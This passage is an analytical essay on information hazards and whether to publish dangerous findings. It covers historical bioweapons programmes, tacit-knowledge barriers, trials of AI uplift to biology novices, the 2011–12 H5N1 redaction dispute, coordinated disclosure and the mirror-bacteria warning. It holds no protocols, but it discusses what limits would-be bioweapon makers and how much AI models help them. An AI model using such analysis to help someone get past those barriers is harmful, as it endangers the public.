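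Some assessments rate the programme more highly. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center describes the anthrax project as "sophisticated" and says that Zawahiri ran it personally, aiming to cause mass casualties in the United States. An American presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the work was further along than intelligence agencies had thought. But the commission acknowledged doubts about the reliability of some of its sources, and the agencies had known so little beforehand that even a modest laboratory would have looked more advanced than they expected.

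If the more sceptical account is right, the warnings led al-Qaeda to spend time on a project it couldn't complete. That wouldn't reassure Ines, because a better funded group might have taken the same encouragement and found the specialist it was looking for.

### Skill that documents leave out

Aum Shinrikyo was much richer. According to the Combating Terrorism Center, it had adequate money and technology, but its biological programme still failed. As a registered religion, it had tax exemptions and some protection from state interference under Japanese law. In the summer of 1993, its members sprayed anthrax from the top of a Tokyo building, but they had only a harmless strain used in vaccines, and there were no known cases of anthrax.

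The same cult succeeded in making a chemical weapon, sarin, and killed more than a dozen people with it in an attack on the subway. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led a study of both programmes for the Center for a New American Security. His team interviewed key members of the cult, some of them on death row (NTI, *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*). The study's second edition, *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), examined the difficulties the cult had in making each kind of agent.

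Danzig's explanation, given at the launch of the first edition, was that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). The comparison is unusually informative because one organisation, with one source of money, attempted both kinds of weapon. Still, different people led the biological and chemical work, so some of the difference in results may have come from their skill.

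Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to convey in writing. A baker can write down how much flour to use, but a beginner with the recipe may still not recognise when the dough is ready. Laboratory work depends on many such judgements, which scientists usually learn by working beside someone who already has the skill.

According to *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons*, a reader's summary of Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), her key argument is that tacit knowledge is the main obstacle to developing bioweapons. The summary calls the book a corrective to the belief that these weapons are easy and cheap to make. Kathleen Vogel argues along similar lines in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), criticising American threat assessments for concentrating on materials and technology while neglecting the social conditions in which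 laboratory work succeeds or fails.

Both have written about a Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. In the 1980s, it received the written procedures for an anthrax weapon that another Soviet site had already developed. Its managers had state support and far more complete documents than any scientific journal would print, but they still had to bring in experienced people from the military laboratories and needed several years to reproduce the product. The Combating Terrorism Center points out that the American and Soviet programmes both had excellent teams from many disciplines and still ran into problems that ended whole lines of research.

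But the Soviet plant did eventually succeed. Its history shows that documents were not enough by themselves, but not how much longer the work would have taken without them. Someone who already has the skill, or can hire it, may gain a great deal from a document that is useless to everyone else. In the autumn of 2001, someone posted anthrax to American politicians and news organisations, and five people died. The FBI eventually attributed the letters to a scientist at an American army laboratory that worked on defences against the disease. If the FBI was right, the only person who killed people with anthrax in this period was the kind of specialist Zawahiri had failed to recruit.

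Crawford and colleagues doubt that skill will remain such a barrier. They argue that as DNA synthesis and laboratory automation improve, the bottleneck is increasingly knowledge and information. They also say that precise technical details have held back weapons programmes in the past, citing Ouagrham-Gormley's book. The book is an awkward source for that claim, because her argument is about skills that published details don't supply. Their prediction could still be right. If a machine can reliably perform a delicate step, nobody needs the skill to do it by hand, and written instructions become more useful.

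NTI also stresses how few past cases analysts have to study. A short run of failures can't rule out a worrying chance of success. Suppose historians could identify ten serious attempts at a mass-casualty biological attack, all of which failed. If each attempt had a 26% chance of succeeding, all ten would still fail about one time in twenty. The historians' count would also leave out any attempts that nobody discovered.

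### A trial with 153 novices

An experiment can provide the comparison missing from the historical record. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI language models help beginners do practical laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI, while the other 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

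Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that used a harmless virus and together modelled how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and the staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from. Before the paper appeared, an advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security considered the risks of publishing it and approved publication.

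The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small, but too few people finished for the trial to rule out an effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by about three quarters, more than doubled it, or had an effect anywhere in between.

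Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the trial. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability that AI helps at all is about 86%. Participants with AI also tended to get further before they gave up or ran out of time, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. These results suggest a modest benefit, though an analysis chosen after the trial deserves less confidence than one planned in advance.

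Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model, which fits the argument about tacit knowledge. Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn some skills, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, more easily from a demonstration than from text. Another result fits the argument less well. The specialists had expected beginners to struggle to keep human cells alive in a dish, a skill that scientists traditionally learn from a mentor, but 55.3% of the group without AI and 68.8% of the group with AI managed it. A determined beginner with videos and unlimited attempts can evidently learn some skills that experts regard as tacit.

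For Ines, the group without AI may be the more interesting one, because it had only published information. Five of its 76 members completed the core tasks within eight weeks, which is a low rate, but these were beginners. However, the researchers had supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and kept the tasks separate, so nobody had to carry out a whole project. A person acting alone and in secret would have to manage without that help.

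The trial provides little evidence about newer AI models. Its participants used models available in mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. They mention newer systems specialised in biology that make fewer errors, and they expect people to become better at getting help from AI. As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models.

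AI helped novices a great deal with tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices weren't getting as much help as they could have. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so comparing them directly is risky, but together they suggest that by early 2026 AI had made the biology much easier to understand and had helped less with doing the lab work by hand.

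If that is right, AI could make some of Ines's pages less worth hiding, since a novice could get the same explanation from a model. It could also make them more dangerous by helping him understand a paper he couldn't have understood before. The trials don't distinguish between these effects, because neither compared people who had a hazardous paper with people who didn't.

### How far the first premise holds

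The claim that publishing detailed knowledge would do net harm is strongest when using the knowledge takes no further skill. A working program that exploits a software flaw is the clearest example, since anyone who copies it can exploit the flaw. A chemical recipe is almost as useful to a trained chemist. In biology, instructions alone seem to help an untrained person much less, and a researcher who fears that any reader could repeat her experiment is probably wrong.

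She has better reason to fear readers who have most of the skills but lack one difficult part of the work, such as a disaffected specialist or a small group that has recruited one. There is almost no direct evidence about how much a publication would help such people, because they are rare and nobody can run a trial on them. A state laboratory could use almost anything she published, but it could also discover most of it on its own.

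Ideas and warnings work differently, because they influence what people attempt. The Japanese and al-Qaeda cases make it plausible that publicly expressing alarm about a weapon can interest a government or a terrorist group in it. Neither case shows that an idea can make up for missing skill, since Japan already had the necessary scientists and al-Qaeda never found any.

To apply this to her own pages, Ines has to ask how much work a reader would still have to do to cause harm. If a competent engineer with ordinary equipment could do that work in a week, her first premise holds. But if it would take a team of specialists two years, publication adds much less risk, and a weaker defence would justify it.

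She may find this hard to judge because, after a year on the work, steps that seem obvious to her may depend on practice her readers lack. Specialists had a similar problem with the novice trial. In a companion forecasting study, experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, but only 6.6% and 5.2% did. Yet the trial's planners had underestimated how many beginners could keep cells alive. Ines should expect to be wrong about some steps too, and she can't easily tell which ones without watching someone else try her instructions.

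## Whether a danger can be described safely without its details

Ines might be able to warn people without giving them instructions. Suppose she uses two of her eleven pages to describe which part of the technology is vulnerable and what would happen if somebody exploited it, and the other nine to explain how to exploit it. She could publish only the two. Her third premise is that no limited disclosure would do better than silence, so the premise is false if this one would.

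### Turchin and Lewis on public warnings

In 2018, Alexey Turchin, who writes about threats to human survival, recommended this compromise as a general policy. He wanted people to discuss catastrophic risks and their prevention openly, and to withhold only dangerous technical knowledge, such as the genome of a virus. Gregory Lewis, a biosecurity researcher, replied that he agreed people should disclose a hazard only when the benefits outweigh the harm, but he didn't think public discussion should be the default, even for material with no technical content.

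Turchin's main argument is that defenders need the full list of risks, because they can't prepare for one they have never heard of, while an attacker needs technical knowledge of only one. Turchin also thought secrecy distorts priorities, because nobody can compare risks that separate groups are keeping to themselves. He believed people overestimate the danger from asteroids and underestimate the danger from biology partly because they discuss asteroids more.

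The difference he describes can also count against publishing. If an attacker needs only one method, a single addition to a public list may be enough for him, while defenders have one more threat to guard against. Turchin's answer is that attackers already have what they need, since so much dangerous biology is in print that another item hardly matters. Lewis rejected this and didn't see how anyone could be confident enough of it to base a strategy on it. Lewis has the stronger argument, because methods differ in how much skill and money they require. A group that can't carry out any of the published methods would gain a great deal from a new one that it could.

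Lewis also denied that there is a clear line between technical details and general ideas. Sometimes it is harder to see that a thing could be misused than to work out how. Suppose a popular padlock springs open when tapped in the right place. A locksmith who announces that tapping opens it, without saying where, has told thieves nearly everything they need, because they can find the place in a few minutes.

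Lewis thinks even a vaguer remark can do harm. If someone writes that nobody is discussing the misuse of a certain technology, readers may start to investigate it. He therefore tries not to publish anything both new and potentially dangerous, and he judges novelty by what a relatively uninformed bad actor would know. By that standard, a fact that specialists could find deep in the scientific literature may still be new. Turchin advised people to search for the idea online, where it has probably already appeared, and then ask one respected scientist in private. He thought an idea that comes to an outsider within a day is probably obvious to experts. That may be true, but it doesn't address Lewis's worry, which is about people who aren't experts.

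They disagreed about the benefits too. Turchin expected publicity to bring funding and the attention of more scientists. Lewis thought that, at least in biology, the people who can reduce a risk are usually few and known, so telling them achieves most of the good that telling everyone would. He added that public discussion can do damage through alarmism or careless remarks that offend the scientists whose help is needed. Both men cited practices in computer security. Turchin pointed out that people who find a flaw publish it if the vendor doesn't reply, while Lewis pointed out that they normally keep it private until there is a fix.

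A third participant raised a difficulty for Lewis. The participant wanted to promote smaller, independent systems for electricity, water and food, partly as protection against disasters, and asked how he could win broad support without mentioning the risks. A few experts can't quietly deliver a remedy that millions of people have to pay for. Lewis's own practice offers a partial answer. He studies defences without first working out the worst attack, so he might ask, for example, how disease surveillance is likely to improve. People can argue publicly for better surveillance by pointing to ordinary epidemics. But this works only if the defence is useful against dangers everybody already knows about.

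Turchin's policy therefore suits a danger that is already known in outline, hard to bring about, and preventable only with many people's help. Lewis's caution makes more sense when hardly anybody has noticed the danger, a capable reader could fill in the gaps, and a handful of people could build the safeguard. Ines's technology is new and has few designers, which favours Lewis's caution, but she still has to work out how much her two pages would reveal.

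### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

In the H5N1 bird flu case, American officials tried to have research published in outline, without the details. The natural virus rarely spreads between people. Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had produced versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu might spread between people. Both teams had American government funding. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

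Part of the information was already public, because Fouchier had announced his result at a conference in September 2011. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes him describing the virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". The press covered the story heavily.

NSABB, the American government's biosecurity advisory board, first reviewed the two papers in October, according to *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (Gottron and Shea, 2012), a report for the American Congress. In December, all 23 members voted to recommend that the journals remove key parts of both papers, according to *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012). The journals would publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details needed to repeat the experiments, and the government would give the full versions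 to people with a legitimate need for them.

*Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (National Academies, 2013) contains the official statements. The Department of Health and Human Services announced the board's advice on 20 December 2011, and the board explained it on 31 January 2012. Its members judged the possible harm unusually large and called their recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences. They still wanted the main result published, because nobody had known whether H5N1 could become contagious between mammals. Governments could prepare for that without knowing how the laboratories had done it.

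The advice wasn't binding, and in 2005 another journal had published a paper about the milk supply's vulnerability to a toxin even though the same department had asked it not to. This time the authors and both journals agreed to cooperate, though *Science* wanted a written plan for giving the missing material to all responsible scientists who asked for it. On 20 January, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, agreed to suspend this kind of work for 60 days.

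On 16 and 17 February, the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva, including the researchers and representatives of countries where the virus was circulating. They read the full and shortened versions of the papers under tight security. They concluded that publishing shortened papers was not workable, and that full publication would be better for public health once there was a plan for explaining the work to the public and a review of its safety.

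The board met again on 29 and 30 March, with access to revised manuscripts, unpublished data about the natural virus and a classified security briefing. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the members unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's after further revision.

The majority thought the revised papers would not enable anyone to cause harm in the near term, because the altered viruses did not seem to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They thought knowing the specific mutations might help laboratories recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. They also feared that other countries would stop cooperating with the United States if it appeared to be hiding useful health information.

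The six dissenters believed that Fouchier's paper would directly enable misuse. They doubted that disease surveillance was good enough to benefit from it soon, and worried that looking for these mutations could distract laboratories from more important ones in nature. One member, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, voted to publish Kawaoka's paper but not Fouchier's. The Scientist's *Flu Review Criticized* reported that on 12 April he sent the National Institutes of Health a letter criticising the second review. According to Gottron and Shea, he complained that a flawed process had led to flawed decisions.

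The government accepted the board's new advice. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June.

### Why nobody could share the missing pages

The December plan depended on a secure way to share the full papers, and none existed. Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* reports that the researcher John Steinbruner and his collaborators had studied a similar scenario about five years earlier. They told the board, to no effect, that the government would need a system for giving such information to a limited set of vetted users. Paul Keim, the board's chairman, said that working out how to distribute the papers was "not our job". Another member, Ken Berns, told Holtcamp that no agency was willing to do it.

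Export controls made sharing even harder. According to GBH's *Bird flu studies mired in export control law limbo* (2012), countries restrict the export of technical information that could be used for weapons, but they normally exempt basic research as long as researchers share their results freely. When the two teams agreed to limit who could read their papers, they lost the exemption and could no longer discuss the details freely with colleagues abroad. The American and Dutch governments had to issue special licences before the March meeting so that foreign experts could read the manuscripts, on paper copies that they had to return. Dutch controls held up Fouchier's paper for a time even after the board changed its mind.

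Under a 1985 directive, American policy on basic research also had no category between open and classified, according to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, and classifying this work was impractical because the scientists had done it in ordinary laboratories.

Withholding the details also posed a diplomatic problem, because under a 2011 WHO agreement countries share samples of flu viruses and expect a share of the benefits from research on them. If the United States had kept the results from some of those countries, they might have stopped sending samples. But giving the details to every laboratory that watched for the virus would have meant trusting many people in many places to keep them confidential. Some participants at the Geneva meeting doubted that the cuts would work, since the methods were not new and a knowledgeable scientist could figure out what was missing.

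By late March, the board's members understood that they had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Michael Imperiale, a member, told GBH that officials had said they could not set up a system "for only some people and not others". Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2013), several of whom had served on the board, give the same account in *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research*. But in its written findings, the board did not list this among its reasons for publishing. It said only that the country urgently needed a way to give sensitive information to selected people. So it is impossible to tell how many of the twelve would have kept to the original plan if the government had been able to carry it out.

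Nobody in the later debate argued that the outline had been too dangerous to release, though some people take the reversal as proof that the compromise can't work. The problem was that the laboratories watching for a pandemic wanted the same details that the board wanted to keep from terrorists, and those laboratories were too numerous and scattered to tell in confidence. Turchin's policy depends on defenders being able to manage with the general picture, but some of these laboratories needed the technical details too.

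The outline also carried a risk, because anyone with bad intentions could learn from it that such a virus was possible. People had long worried about a contagious bird flu, but a capable group now had less reason to fear that years of work on one would fail. The board accepted this risk so that governments would take the natural threat more seriously.

In the botulinum toxin case, a journal did publish shortened papers the following year. At the scientists' request, it waived its usual rule that authors deposit genetic sequences in a public database. Casadevall and colleagues praised the decision and knew of no earlier example in the life sciences. But they wondered who would count as a responsible scientist, who would preserve the data, and when the secrecy would end. They also weren't sure the arrangement complied with export law.

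Publishing research without its dangerous details has remained unusual. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* recounts later disputes over another bird flu virus and over the synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox, in which editors and reviewers eventually decided to publish. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* still recommends developing criteria for removing or delaying details, along with secure platforms that would give users different levels of access.

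### How hiding something draws attention to it

Trying to suppress information can backfire, as the attempt to ban *Spycatcher* did. This is called the Streisand effect, after Barbra Streisand, whose lawsuit over a photograph of her house made the photograph famous. Lewis and colleagues warn that a late attempt at secrecy is especially likely to backfire. When people argue publicly over whether scientists should have released a finding, bad actors learn which approaches experts think are most dangerous. The publicity also rewards researchers who want notoriety or citations.

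A gap can reveal something even without an argument. According to the encyclopedia article *Streisand effect*, it emerged in 2020 that people could use blank areas in the Chinese company Baidu's online maps to find a network of buildings that looked like prisons and internment camps. Similarly, a scientific paper with one section missing may show a specialist which step to work on.

Most evidence for the effect is anecdotal, which makes it a poor guide to how often the effect happens. The known cases are mainly failures, because hardly anyone hears about suppression that succeeds. Timing can also mislead people about the cause. The same article reports that in October 2020, after Twitter blocked a newspaper story about Hunter Biden, the son of a presidential candidate, shares of the story rose from about 5,500 to about 10,000 every 15 minutes. The block may have caused the rise, but the story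 was already spreading quickly and might have kept growing anyway.

A study of book bans in American libraries provides better evidence, because it compared banned books with similar unbanned ones. Library Journal's *Book Bans in American Libraries* reports that the study used lending records from 38 states between January 2021 and June 2022. Bans increased lending of the affected books by 12% in the states that banned them and by 11.2% in states that didn't. They increased lending of books that were widely discussed on Twitter but had no effect on books that got little attention there. George Mason University's *Book bans are not what they seem* (2025) adds that the controversy can particularly benefit lesser-known authors.

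The comparison with dangerous research is loose. A reader who hears about a banned novel can usually still find a copy, but nobody can get hold of the nine pages in Ines's drawer, so publicity could only encourage people to look for the method themselves. If it made them 12% more likely to find it, the rediscovery rate in her worked example would rise from 10% to 11.2% a year, and the average wait would fall from ten years to about nine. She would still achieve most of what she wanted by staying silent. But an average for library books could badly understate the effect on an obscure danger. If nobody is looking for her method now, a public row could prompt the first few people to start, and a percentage increase can't represent a rise from zero.

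Ines would face this problem only if other people knew that she was hiding something. In 2011, the discoverer had already announced the result at a conference before the board considered it, so readers were bound to notice any cuts. Ines hasn't told anyone, so she can leave the method out of her spring report and write about the rest of her work without leaving a visible gap. But if she first gives a talk about a terrible danger and then refuses to explain it, she will create an attention hazard and may still be unable to keep the secret.

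She should therefore decide what to withhold before she announces anything. Once the news is out, secrecy may still protect the details, but it cannot hide that there is something to find, and a fight over the secrecy may alert more people. Publishing everything calmly could then be safer than conspicuously leaving parts out, especially if experts can easily fill them in.

### Finding where the danger lies

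To judge whether an outline is safe, Ines can imagine a hostile group skilled enough to use her method and ask how long it would need to do so under four conditions. The group could receive no prompt, hear only that her field is worth searching, read her two-page outline, or have all eleven pages. The table gives invented answers, in years, for three hazards.

| Where most of the danger lies | No prompt | Told the field | Given the outline | Given everything |
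|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 30 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Idea | 30 | 25 | 3 | 2 |
| Details | 30 | 28 | 25 | 2 |

Full publication saves the group 28 years in every row. If most of the danger lies in the details, the outline saves the group only five years, and Ines can preserve the other 23 years of delay by withholding nine pages. If most of it lies in the idea, the outline saves the group 27 years, and withholding the nine pages preserves only one year of delay. In that case she could still say publicly that the field needs more safety research, which would save the group five years. If most of the danger lies in attention, even that remark would save the group 26 years.

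The same method can give different answers as circumstances change. Once a newspaper has made the field notorious, the group no longer needs a prompt, so the first figure in the attention row falls from 30 to about 4. Ines then risks much less by discussing the field. Turchin similarly argued that a danger is safer to mention when people already talk about it widely.

Which row is right also depends on whom she fears. A specialist may need only the outline, while a less skilled group may need the other nine pages too. She should fill in the table separately for each and give more weight to whichever is more likely to try.

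She then has to ask the same question about the engineers. If her two pages tell them which part to redesign, they can start work while the method stays private. If they need the other nine pages, publishing only the two would give hostile readers a start without enabling the engineers to build the safeguard.

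## Telling only those who can act, and telling everyone later

Ines could also give the engineers all eleven pages and publish nothing until they have built the safeguard. The engineers would have everything they needed, and hostile readers would learn nothing unless somebody leaked the pages. This plan combines targeted and delayed disclosure. If it does better than silence, her third premise is false.

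### What silence costs defenders

Withholding information hinders defenders only if one of them would have used it to prevent harm. A 2001 Australian experiment, in which an altered mousepox virus killed vaccinated mice, gives some idea of who such defenders might be.

The case against publishing the mousepox result was strong because someone might alter smallpox in the same way. Smallpox kills 30% of those it infects, according to Lewis and colleagues, and it killed more people in the twentieth century than all wars combined. They regard the release of a vaccine-resistant smallpox as a threat to civilisation, and they think the mousepox result would have given anyone planning such a release much of the information they needed. In their view, the usual reasons for disclosure, such as raising the alarm, must be stronger than usual to justify it in a case like this.

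Another group at the same institution objected that the result was predictable and that the team should therefore never have tried the experiment. If the result was predictable, the case for secrecy is also weaker, because a skilled adversary could have predicted it too.

The Australian government was thinking mainly about accidents by other teams, who would have had no warning if the finding had been kept secret. Lewis and colleagues mention stories of researchers who got a surprising and possibly dangerous result, destroyed their virus stocks and never published. These stories are hard to check, but if they are true, each laboratory dealt with its own problem and left other laboratories to get the same result without warning.

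The claim that the paper also prompted work on smallpox drugs is plausible but hard to establish. The paper came out in early 2001, and the anthrax letters that autumn led the American government to spend heavily on defences against smallpox. The government might well have funded drug research without the mousepox result, which mainly gave a specific reason not to rely on the vaccine alone.

The two benefits depended on informing different people. A few government agencies and laboratories could have started work on drugs after a confidential briefing. But a warning about accidents had to reach everyone who might alter such a virus, and nobody had a list of those people. So the benefit of developing drugs is a better argument for targeted disclosure than for publication, while the Australian government's reasoning supports publication.

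### A third option in the worked example

The two-option model included only publication and silence. In that example, publication adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, and an early defence removes either 0.05 points or 0.2. If the engineers, working in confidence, could achieve 80% of what an open effort would, telling them would remove 0.04 points of risk in the less favourable case. A leak would add the full 0.1 points, so the expected added risk is 0.1 points times the chance of a leak. Telling the engineers is therefore safer than silence as long as that chance is below 40%.

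The table shows the net reduction in risk, in percentage points, for each option.

| Option | If defence removes 0.05 points | If defence removes 0.2 points |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0 | 0 |
| Publication | −0.05 | 0.10 |
| Engineers only, 10% chance of a leak | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Engineers only, 40% chance of a leak | 0 | 0.12 |
| Engineers only, 60% chance of a leak | −0.02 | 0.10 |
| Engineers only, 80% chance of a leak | −0.04 | 0.08 |

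When the defence is worth 0.2 points, silence is the worst option in every row, and publication is better than telling the engineers only if the chance of a leak is above 60%. If Ines thinks the two cases are equally likely, telling the engineers is better than silence unless a leak is certain, and better than publication if the chance of a leak is below 75%.

These results depend on invented figures, including the 80%, and on several assumptions. The first is that a leak does as much damage as publication on the first day, although a leak in the fifth year would do less, and one after the safeguard is finished might do almost none. The others are that the leaked pages help no additional defenders, that none of the engineers is hostile, and that nobody can guess the danger by watching them work. The last is the most doubtful, because a company that suddenly redesigns one component may show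 an attentive rival where to look.

The 40% limit applies to the combined chance of a leak from everyone Ines tells. If each person independently has a 5% chance of leaking the pages, ten people are enough to reach it, and at 1% each, about fifty are. She may therefore do better to tell fewer people, even if they achieve less. Two people at 5% each add about 0.01 points of risk, so telling them is worthwhile if they can provide even a quarter of the smaller defence. She should tell a third person only if that person would contribute more to the safeguard than to the risk of a leak.

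### How software developers do it

Software developers call this arrangement coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the vendor and sets a date for publishing the details. The vendor writes and distributes a fix. On that date the finder publishes, usually even if the vendor has not finished. Project Zero, a team at Google that looks for flaws in widely used products, normally allows 90 days. If the vendor meets that deadline, the team waits another 30 days so that users can install the fix. If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor gets seven days.

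The private notice gives the vendor a head start over attackers. The deadline discourages delay, because a vendor that expects permanent silence can put off the fix indefinitely. Publication lets users check that they are protected and helps other programmers avoid the same mistake.

This works because an identifiable party can issue a fix. The vendor can usually confirm the flaw safely and quickly, and can then copy the fix to millions of machines at almost no cost. Once people have installed it, the details of the flaw are nearly harmless.

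Many catastrophic risks lack these features. Nobody can patch the human immune system, and a vaccine takes much longer to develop than most software patches. Somebody then has to manufacture it and persuade people to take it. Confirming that the danger is real may also require a dangerous experiment. Ines's case is closer to software than most because her technology has designers who could change it, but they may have to replace equipment that customers already own.

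The deadline is the hardest part to copy. A finder can credibly threaten to publish a browser flaw because the damage, though sometimes serious, is limited. If Ines tells a manufacturer that she will publish a method of mass killing in 90 days, the manufacturer may not believe her, and she probably shouldn't intend to publish it. She needs a threat she would be willing to carry out, such as going to the regulator.

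By 2026, AI tools were making the 90-day deadline harder to defend even for software. If people kept rediscovering a flaw as often as they did in the PHP case, roughly once every three weeks, there would be only about a 1% chance that nobody else would find it within 90 days. One case can't establish a general rate, but in projects like that one, a long deadline mostly gives attackers more time.

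At the same time, vendors needed more time. The surge in reports to the Linux kernel's security list would bring between 450 and 900 in 90 days, compared with about 30 before. The kernel's developers avoided having to set a shorter deadline by asking people to report AI-found bugs publicly. Waiting to publish details after a fix also protects users less than it did, because AI models can now quickly turn a public fix into an exploit. In effect, the vendor may be disclosing the flaw on the day it releases the fix.

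### How the mirror bacteria warning became public

Between 2019 and 2024, a group of biologists went from worrying privately about mirror bacteria, which nobody had made, to warning the public about them. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves, and life generally uses only one. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Immune systems and the viruses that kill bacteria both recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, so both might fail against a mirror bacterium, which could infect people, animals and plants with little in nature to stop it.

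The basic idea was already public in 1992, when two chemists at Purdue University published a letter warning that escaped mirror life would be immune to attack from normal life (McCarty and Moorhouse, *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*). Hardly anyone acted on the warning. In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest exciting projects to the US National Science Foundation, and one of their main proposals was to make mirror bacteria. John Glass, a biologist who was there, recalled that everybody thought the idea was cool and that nobody in the room specialised in immunology or infectious disease (Ornes, 2026, *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*). The foundation awarded a $3 million grant that year, and Chinese and German funders supported work in the field.

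Accounts of who first raised the concern differ slightly, though both may be true. Ornes reports that someone at Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, suggested looking into mirror life, and that in 2019 the organisation began to fund biosecurity research by Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT. Zimmer (2024) writes in the *New York Times* that Esvelt had vaguely wondered about the risk before and took his concerns to Open Philanthropy.

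In February 2022, Esvelt described the danger over dinner to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who studies infectious disease, hoping Relman would tell him what he had missed. Relman couldn't, so he asked ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists he knew well, and they couldn't either. From late 2023, a larger group tried to refute the claim that mirror cells would threaten humanity. The group included Kate Adamala, who had shared the 2019 grant. Vaughn Cooper, a microbiologist in the group, told Zimmer that they had done their best to "shoot it down" and failed.

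In the second half of 2024, the group wrote up its findings and began briefing people who might have to act on them. Relman spoke to officials at the White House and the National Security Agency. Others briefed American research funders, the United Nations, the British and Singaporean governments, and Brazilian funding organisations. Glass said the group had reached the Chinese government only indirectly. According to Zadeh's *The Doomsday Organism*, Glass also briefed a security committee of synthetic biologists a few weeks before publication, on condition that they keep the findings confidential until the paper came out.

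Thirty-eight scientists published an article in *Science* and a 299-page technical report on 12 December 2024. This was almost three years after the dinner and more than five years after Open Philanthropy began funding Esvelt's work.

### Why the group published

The scientists wrote in the report that they did not think drawing attention to a threat was always the best way to reduce it, but they gave two reasons for drawing attention to this one.

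One was that well-meaning scientists would probably have created mirror bacteria eventually if nobody had objected, and could have caused irreversible harm by accident. The group could privately warn the scientists it knew about, but not the students who would enter the field ten years later.

The other reason concerned misuse. The authors estimated that creating a mirror bacterium within a decade would take an effort comparable to the Human Genome Project, with many skilled scientists, a large budget and easy access to specialised supplies. A hostile group would have trouble doing that alone but could benefit if legitimate scientists did most of the work first. The authors hoped to keep the task out of such a group's reach by persuading those scientists to avoid certain steps, while telling the group very little it could use soon.

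The second reason depends on the task staying difficult. Zadeh reports that George Church, a geneticist and one of the 38 authors, told *Harvard Magazine* that somebody "sufficiently mischievous" could already start with published work and build on it. Finishing would be much harder, and Glass's institute, the J. Craig Venter Institute, estimated that the capability was at least a decade away. But if Church is right, the authors had less time than the comparison with the Human Genome Project suggests.

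Zimmer reports that Adamala and her colleagues abandoned their work on mirror cells because of the group's private conversations. Targeted disclosure had therefore stopped some of the people closest to making such cells before the public knew about the risk. It had also given immunologists and ecologists time to look for mistakes, which a lone biologist with an alarming theory could not have done for himself.

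The delay also had a drawback, because scientists outside the group kept working without knowing its concerns. In 2022, for instance, two researchers in China reported mirror enzymes that could make mirror RNA, one of many steps towards a mirror cell. Such enzymes may be useful in medicine, and the researchers might have continued even after a warning, but they had no chance to consider the group's arguments.

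By late 2024, the secret would have been hard to keep anyway. If each person who knew had a 1% chance of leaking it (an invented figure), there would have been a 32% chance that at least one of the 38 authors would do so, and they had also briefed officials in several countries. A leak would also have been a worse way for other scientists to find out, because they would have heard the frightening conclusion without the 299 pages of reasoning to check.

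### What followed in 2025 and 2026

After a meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Two of the original authors wrote in Think Global Health that year that, as far as their team knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. They could not know about secret work, and few groups had been pursuing the goal. The result is still unusual, because some of these scientists gave up a project they had wanted to pursue for years.

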